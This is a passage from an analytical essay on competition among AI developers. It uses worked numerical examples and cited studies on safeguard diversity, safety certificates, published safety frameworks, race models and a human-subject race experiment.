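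Attackers also benefit when developers share a safeguard, because one jailbreak can then work on every developer's models. A developer could avoid this by choosing a different safeguard, but if the alternative is worse, its models would fail more often. In the next table, all three developers start with the shared safeguard, which fails 5% of the time, and one replaces it with an independent alternative. Each failure does 10 units of harm, and the last column shows how much extra harm a joint failure would have to do for the replacement to be worthwhile.

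| Third developer's safeguard | Average number of failures | Chance that all three fail | Extra harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, fails 5% of the time | 0.15 | 5% | – |
| Different, fails 10% of the time | 0.20 | 0.5% | More than 11 |
| Different, fails 30% of the time | 0.40 | 1.5% | More than 71 |

Using a slightly worse safeguard for the sake of variety is worthwhile if the extra harm from a joint failure is a little greater than the harm from one ordinary failure. Using a much worse one is worthwhile only if that extra harm exceeds the harm from seven ordinary failures. A rule requiring every developer to use a different safeguard could easily do more harm than good. A rule that set the required result but let developers choose the method would at least allow variety where it had little downside.

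Adding a different safeguard is easier to justify than replacing a good one. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A second safeguard that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. One that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if they are less reliable on their own.

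They also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Every developer could then use the best safeguard while keeping a different one ready as a replacement. A reserve method would shorten a shared failure but could not prevent the first harm, so it is most useful against faults that developers can detect early and recover from.

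## Safety as a selling point when every developer claims it

Developers choose safeguards partly for how well they work and partly for how they look to other people. Customers may prefer a supplier whose models seem unlikely to cause trouble, and researchers may prefer an employer that takes the dangers seriously. Investors worry about lawsuits, and regulators may be easier on a company they trust. A precaution that makes a developer stand out to any of these groups can recover its cost, at least until rivals adopt it too.

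### The race to the top

Anthropic has a strategy based on this, which it calls a "race to the top". In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dario Amodei said the aim was to push other developers "to do the right thing by setting an example". His main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for years without any commercial use and published the results. According to Amodei, this work often attracted recruits, and he told them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies soon had interpretability teams too. He admitted that this "takes away our competitive advantage" but thought it was good for the wider system, and said Anthropic then had to find something new to lead on.

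The strategy works only if someone rewards safety enough to cover its cost and can tell real precautions from imitations. Rivals also have to copy good practices, and for precautions such as weight security, even the least careful developers have to adopt them. But if rivals copy a practice too quickly, the developer that introduced it may never recover what it spent.

Suppose a new practice costs 12 to develop and earns its inventor 10 a year until rivals copy it. If they take 17 months, the inventor makes a profit of about 2. If they take three months, it loses 9.5, although the public benefits from wide adoption 14 months sooner. A developer that cares about safety for its own sake might accept that loss, but one that wants only the commercial advantage would not develop the practice.

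### When customers can tell who is careful

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence modelled how employers might judge workers whose ability they can't observe. If education is easier for more able workers, a degree can identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. The same reasoning applies to safety certificates.

Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and customers would pay 10 more for a model if they knew its developer was careful. A demanding certificate costs a careless developer 12 and a careful one 4, because the careful one already does most of what the certificate requires. A weaker certificate costs the careless developer 3 and the careful one 2.

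| Certificate | Who obtains it | Premium | Careful developer's gain | Careless developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | Careful developers only | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak | All developers | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A careless developer would lose 2 by obtaining the demanding certificate, so it doesn't, and customers can trust the certificate. But if only careful developers had the weak certificate, a careless developer could gain 7 by obtaining it too. Once every developer has it, customers can't tell which half are careful, so they pay only half the premium. Still, no developer can afford to drop the certificate, because customers would then assume the developer was careless.

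The weak certificate is a waste as a signal, because without any certificate customers would still pay 5 extra on average and developers would save the 2 or 3 it costs. But it may be worth having for what it requires. Suppose a careful developer's models do 2 units of harm and a careless one's do 20. The weak certificate requires a basic safeguard that the careful developer already has and that cuts the careless developer's harm to 12. With one developer of each kind, total harm is 14 under the weak certificate and, if no customers switch, 22 under the demanding one. If harm grows in proportion to use, the demanding certificate would match the weak one only if it led about 44% of the careless developer's customers to switch to the careful one. If the weak certificate requires only a document, harm stays at 22 and customers still learn nothing from it.

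Greater demand for safety can also make a good signal less reliable. The demanding certificate works because the premium of 10 is more than it costs careful developers to get certified but less than the 12 it costs careless ones. If customers came to value care at 15, some careless developers would pay the 12. In a large industry, they would keep joining until one certified developer in five was careless and the premium had fallen to 12.

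### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Safety frameworks are a good test of these ideas, because developers publish them voluntarily and outsiders can compare them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
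| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The twelve companies' frameworks differ in their details, but not in whether they cover accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored those details on 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally important areas. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher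 than a statement that it "may". Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues then combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that adopted the best existing practice for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

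| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Most companies had not copied the best provisions, even though these were already public, which weakens the case for a race to the top. The gap between the best provisions and common practice is widest in governance, where other industries also offer well-tested models. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promises annual outside audits, OpenAI has a standing group of safety advisers, and Anthropic has an officer responsible for its policy. In risk analysis, even the best provisions score poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main problem in governance is that companies haven't adopted good practices that already exist, while good methods of risk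 analysis may not exist yet.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders may have something to learn from the others. But Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies further behind face less pressure to keep their promises. That would reverse Spence's model, because an ambitious promise is easiest to make for a company that doesn't expect to have to keep it. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a company takes great care.

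The gaps between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves, because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. The ranking also needs some caution, because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came third. In addition, the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

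### Scores for documents and scores for conduct

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including how they test models, how they share information and what their safety frameworks contain. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026. No company earned more than a C+ overall, and grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B− to F.

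The next table compares the five leading developers. The averages, in which an A is worth 4, come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The other index results come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Developer | Framework score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1st, C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2nd, C (2.28) |
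| Meta | 21% | 4th |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3rd, C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | 7th, F |

The two assessments rank the same two companies highest but differ on xAI, whose framework scored close to the median while the company failed overall. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A customer who read only the frameworks would see little difference between xAI and Google DeepMind.

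### Evidence that anyone pays for safety

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists the race to the top among the company's values and adds that "the market agrees" about the importance of safe systems, but it cites no sales figures or surveys. The best-known sign of consumer support is indirect. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* repeats an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. Some people may have downloaded the app because they admired the refusal, and others because they had just heard of the app. Even if admiration explains most of the downloads, admiring a stand against the military is different from paying more for a model with better safeguards.

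Customers punish faults they notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive promising on a Sunday to fix a model's behaviour as soon as possible, and argues that when one company repairs such a fault, its competitors have to follow. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had never used the model. If a safeguard prevents 1,000 units of harm and only one of them would fall on the developer's customers, self-interested customers will pay no more for the safeguard than avoiding that one unit is worth to them.

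The case that employees reward safety is somewhat stronger. Amodei's story about interpretability explains how hiring could spread a practice, and staff can see more of a company's conduct than customers can. However, Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's appeal. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also think investors could use such assessments to judge a company's exposure to risk. That is a reason to expect investors to reward safety, though not evidence that they do.

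Regulators can also reward an early adopter by making its practice compulsory. Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind its policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such a law stops rivals from undercutting the early adopter by skipping the practice, since they have to bear its cost too, although the early adopter can't charge extra for doing what everyone must do.

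### What rivals have copied

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and that some companies later built filters resembling Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted a framework after Anthropic did, and say many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

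Besides competition, a pledge at a summit in Seoul gave companies a reason to write safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish them, and four more joined later. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Anthropic's example probably shaped what the later frameworks contained.

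Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a safety framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish full frameworks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 is only months behind the leading American models, so these developers are among those whose adoption of safeguards against misuse matters most. *Don't rely on a race to the top* uses the term "adoption problem" for the fact that competition can make some developers safer but doesn't ensure that every relevant developer is safe enough. The essay therefore also argues for "lifting up the floor".

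Developers can also copy one another in weakening their safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By June, the Future of Life Institute's panel had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic can't have caused all of the changes, because some came earlier. In 2025 Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that would review its decisions, and xAI replaced a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them information. Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models, so the framework became broader even as it became less specific about who would review decisions.

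Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the costs are comparable. The promise is designed to raise standards. It would spread good practice, but it could also shorten the advantage a rival gains by improving first. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price can have a similar effect, because competitors then have less to gain from cutting their prices.

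### Publicity and what outsiders can check

Some critics regard much of what developers say about safety as publicity. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Assessments may encourage such statements. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, much as a developer may tune its model to score well on a test.

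The usual reply is that a public claim gives outsiders something to check. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to share those results. Critics could point to a broken promise only because xAI had made one in public. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, such as with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. This pattern is consistent with companies putting the most effort into promises that outsiders can see them keep, though securing weights is also expensive.

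Inspections can make a weak signal informative again. In the earlier example, the weak certificate cost a careless developer 3. Suppose the certificate now includes a promise that only careful developers will keep, and anyone who breaks it pays a penalty of 10 if inspectors find out. If inspectors catch 80% of broken promises, the careless developer's expected cost rises to 11, above the premium of 10. Only careful developers then obtain the certificate, which still costs them 2. If inspectors catch 50%, the expected cost is 8, and some careless developers will take the risk.

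California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. In 2024 Amodei estimated spending on leading models at roughly $1 billion, a thousand times as much, so most of the penalty would probably have to come from damage to the company's reputation. It is also still unclear what counts as a violation.

A developer can avoid penalties by promising less. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for hacking ability, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish their reasons for such changes, so that outsiders can judge whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. They cite Anthropic's public explanation for dropping its pause commitment as evidence that companies can do this.

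## Why racing developers cut precautions they would prefer to keep

Some precautions, such as a longer test before release, take time as well as money, and in a race the time can matter much more. Suppose an extra month of testing would save a developer 10 in expected losses and cost it 3 in delayed sales. With no close rival, the test is worth 7 to the developer. Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and a month's delay brings a 20% chance of losing a lead worth 60. That adds an expected cost of 12, so the test is worth −5 and the developer skips it.

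The test would find just as many faults and benefit the public just as much as before, and only its value to the developer has changed. If both developers tested for the extra month, neither would fall behind and each would gain 7, but neither can get that result by testing alone.

### The leader's choice in a two-team race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

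A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat and expect s(1 − e). Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Overtaking is better for the follower when

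s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety at which the follower has no reason to overtake. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety. The next table shows the follower's options when the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5.

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it accepts defeat | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
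|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The leader settles on a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. Its expected payoff is 0.6, and the follower's is 0.3. The race makes both teams worse off. If both had kept complete safety, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.5.

With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. Reducing enmity would raise the safety level. At the original lead of 0.3, the leader would choose complete safety if enmity were 0.3 or less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

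### Why more rivals and more information can raise the risk

The next table gives the chance of disaster according to the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
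| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

When every team knows where the others stand, more teams mean a closer race. The average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. When no team knows any team's position, including its own, a team in a larger field is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the extra risk from cutting safety, but the cut improves its chance of winning by as much as in a smaller field.

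Information raises the risk because teams can see when a race is close. With two teams and no information, neither gains by cutting safety. When they know each other's capability, the leader cuts safety if its lead is less than 1, which happens in three out of four races. In the remaining races the leader is far ahead and stays completely safe, but it would have been just as safe without the information, so these races don't offset the added risk in the close ones.

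Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. For example, if capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Information about a rival can encourage or discourage precautions, depending on what it reveals. In the assurance game, credible information helps developers cooperate, because knowing that a rival is keeping its precautions can make a developer more willing to keep its own. Knowing that the rival is close behind can make it less willing, and public tests of ability tell today's developers a good deal about how close their rivals are. Keeping progress secret is not a simple remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy can get in the way of the trust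 that an agreement needs.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to put more into speed and raises the risk of disaster if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they can expect to lose from reaching AGI.

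*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that racing towards an expected loss can be rational because the winner and the loser suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 100 and, whoever wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves each developer 2,000 worse off. The winner's expected payoff is −100 and the loser's is −200. Winning is better by 100 however bad the disaster is, because the disaster harms both equally.

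This reasoning holds only if the rival would reach AGI anyway, and at the same risk of disaster. If a developer's own haste makes disaster more likely, the expected harm is no longer the same whichever developer wins. The follower in the two-team race, for instance, has to consider that it can win only by being less safe than the leader.

### When unsafe development spreads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out their best choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whatever conduct has been most successful. Its main model simulates 100 developers that race in pairs. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

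The important case is a short race in which the final prize is worth far more than any sales along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per unit of time when developers work at the safe speed, and developers that tie share it.

- Two safe developers get 50 each.
- Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish s times as fast, so each can expect 50s(1 − p).
- An unsafe developer beats a safe one and can expect 100s(1 − p), while the safe one gets almost nothing.

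Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when 50 > 50s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s. With enough developers, though, the behavior more likely to spread is the one that does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer averages 25 against such a rival and an unsafe one averages 75s(1 − p), so safety is more likely to spread only above a higher threshold, p > 1 − 1/(3s).

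If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of disaster | Each gets if both are safe | Each gets if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer gets against a safe one | Conduct that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

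Below 33%, developers do better collectively by being fast. Above 78%, they do better by being safe, and safe conduct spreads. Between the two, unsafe conduct spreads even though every developer would be better off if all were safe.

That middle range contains both of the games described at the start. At a risk of 60%, a developer gains by cutting precautions even if its rival keeps them, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, cutting precautions against a safe rival would get it 45 instead of 50, so it would rather keep them if its rival does, as in an assurance game. Developers still cut precautions in that game because one that wrongly trusts its rival gets almost nothing. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at 67%, so trust alone could solve the problem only above that level.

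The middle range widens with the number of developers, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins. With five developers, the range runs from 33% to 94%.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could do harm when the risk is below the lower threshold, but they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers gain 10 each compared with two safe ones. If the expected harm to everyone else is more than 20 on the same scale, society loses. They also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the safe developer in the race too, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. This is limited reassurance, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose in this model, and the new version still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

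The upper threshold also depends on the odd assumption that a safe developer gets no prize even when its unsafe rival has a disaster. If the safe developer took the prize in those cases, the threshold in the example would fall from 78% to about 54%. Han and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including the assumption that unsafe conduct never slows the race, although its discovery might.

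### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a similar race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on the evolutionary model, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. After five rounds, each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize worth £2.

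A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered the hypotheses that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect to earn little more than a tenth as much as two who were always safe, so many people took risks that the payoffs did not justify.

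The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk when it is low enough. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%, and the difference in unsafe choices was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

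The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing that their original hypotheses had failed. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. For someone who had just chosen safely and was in an average position in the race, the coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 and would raise an even chance of choosing unsafely to about 65%. In the preregistered model, the coefficient was only 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

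The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just chosen unsafely, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafely again.

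A rival's unsafe choice may also have been a response to the participant's own earlier conduct, so the researchers don't claim that it caused the participant to act unsafely. The experiment also can't show whether people would have been safer without a rival, because every participant had one. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The results fit the idea that unsafe conduct spreads by imitation or self-defence, but they are poor evidence of how far a real developer would cut precautions.

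### What is documented about real developers

The argument that competition shortens testing at real companies relies more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who delay a release for more tests risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. They see a similar trade-off for countries that treat AI as strategically important. They also find that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work in the long term is limited.

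Some tests are short. Irregular, for example, typically has to finish its tests in two or three days. Competition is a likely reason for such deadlines, but poor planning could also cause them, and better tools can make a short test as thorough as an older, longer one. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the tests a developer ran when a rival was about to release a model with those it ran at other times.

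Developers have also kept or added precautions while competing hard. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI paused internal use of a model after incidents during long tasks. These cases show that competition does not eliminate every precaution. In the 2025 cases, however, the companies added safeguards rather than cancelling the releases, as one would expect if developers in a race accept extra expense more readily than delay.

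### How liability and customers can make safety pay

Skipping precautions can also slow a developer down. Suppose a two-week test would prevent a 30% chance of an incident that halts work for eight weeks. Skipping the test then causes an average delay of 2.4 weeks, which is longer than the test takes, so even a developer that cares only about speed should run it. The models above leave out this effect because skipping precautions always makes a developer faster in them.

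Liability can also change the result because, unlike a shared catastrophe, it falls only on the developer responsible. If the winner of the two-team race has to pay a penalty L when its AI causes a disaster, the follower's payoff from overtaking falls to (s − Δ) − L(1 − s + Δ), while its payoff from accepting defeat stays the same. The next table again uses a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Penalty, as a share of the prize | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
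|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0% |

The leader becomes safer mainly because the penalty deters the follower from overtaking, so a fairly modest penalty has a large effect. But the penalty works only if developers expect to pay it, and no developer could pay for a large enough disaster. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure whether existing liability law can deal with AI, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. If courts held the developer liable for only one disaster in five, the penalty would have to be 2.5 times the prize to have the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of half the prize.

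Customers and reputation can have a similar effect if outsiders discover unsafe conduct. Han and colleagues modelled this in a long race, where the final prize is so distant that developers depend mainly on sales in each round. An unsafe developer that is caught sells nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. In their standard example, the market is worth 4 a round, safety costs 1, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If half the developers are always safe, the other half are unsafe, and there is no detection, the safe ones do better only when the chance of disaster is above 64%. With a 50% chance of detection in each round, the safe ones do better even when there is no chance of disaster.

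This assumes that customers leave an unsafe developer immediately, but there is little evidence that real customers pay for safety. Detection also has almost no effect in a short race, because the sales lost in one round are tiny compared with the prize. So a developer that expects to win a decisive lead soon has the least reason to worry about losing customers.

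## Slowing down alone and slowing down together

If every developer slows down equally, none of them falls behind. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to give regulation and society time to adjust if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

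Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not go as far. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis also wished for "a slightly slower pace", and that Amodei agreed, saying, "I would prefer that." Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to reach.

Transformer calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but an assurance game fits these remarks just as well, because Hassabis's answer suggests that he would stop if he were certain his rivals had stopped. His answer is weak evidence, since nobody was offering him such a pause.

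### Gan's model of a shared catastrophe

The economist Li Gan has tried to calculate how much faster developers go when they race. In a November working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) follows three developers through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

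Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research. It chooses how much to use for research into more capable models, and the rest goes to serving customers.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives. In Gan's model, having a dangerous model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. In the main version, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer knows more when it reaches each level but spends longer there. Slowing down helps in this version because the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

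A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer that arrives one year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

These assumptions explain why a developer would wait with the others but not alone. If all three wait one more month, each loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because its profits come later. Their odds of winning the prize don't change, so the delay is worthwhile if it improves everyone's chance of survival by more than 0.25%.

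A developer that waits alone loses another 2.5% because it is less likely to win, for a total loss of 2.75%. It also reduces only its own third of the hazard. So it will wait only if the same delay by all three would improve survival by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold for waiting together.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
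|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the research share at 0.06%, which gives the three developers the highest combined payoff and is close to a complete pause. Takeoff still ends because compute doubles every six months, leaving each developer with nearly 2,900 times its starting compute after 69 months.

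In this model, more safety research is a poor substitute for slowing down. If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the common rule on speed, it would fall to 5.8% even if safety spending stayed at 5% of compute, and to 4.1% if safety spending rose to 25%.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

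Gan also calculated what happens if one developer limits its research and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In Gan's model, one developer in three slowing down alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the benefit of a common rule. Gan rightly concludes that this is much less than the rule achieves, but it is not far short of the third one might expect. Slowing down alone is therefore much more useful to the public in this model than securing weights alone would be when a thief can steal equally good weights elsewhere.

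The developer that slows down gets that benefit but loses most of its chance of winning the prize. Gan's formulas imply that this chance falls from 33% to about 1% at a research share of 0.06%. The next table uses the formulas to calculate each developer's expected payoff, counting the prize as 3 and what a surviving developer has without it as 1.

| Arrangement | Restrained developer | Each rival |
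|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One follows the 0.06% limit alone | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| All three follow it | 1.58 | 1.58 |

A developer that restrains itself alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles because the rivals are safer and have one fewer competitor. On these numbers, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, so a purely voluntary rule would not last. If the other two followed the limit, a developer that went back to a 50% research share could expect a payoff of 2.24 instead of 1.58.

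Restraint also becomes more valuable to the public as more developers adopt it. To set aside how rivals respond, suppose every developer that ignores the limit stays at 50%.

| Developers following the limit | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from the latest adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | – |
| 1 | 61.1% | 13.9 points |
| 2 | 39.5% | 21.6 points |
| 3 | 5.8% | 33.7 points |

Each adopter removes the same amount of hazard, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.56. This adds more percentage points when the chance is already high, so the last adopter prevents more than twice as much risk as the first.

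Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow developers to the common pace. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### How much depends on the 75%

The 75% is an input to Gan's model. Like the 18 months and the three developers, it comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The model therefore can't show that real developers race this hard because of the prize.

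At a lower risk, slowing down helps less.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction from the common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
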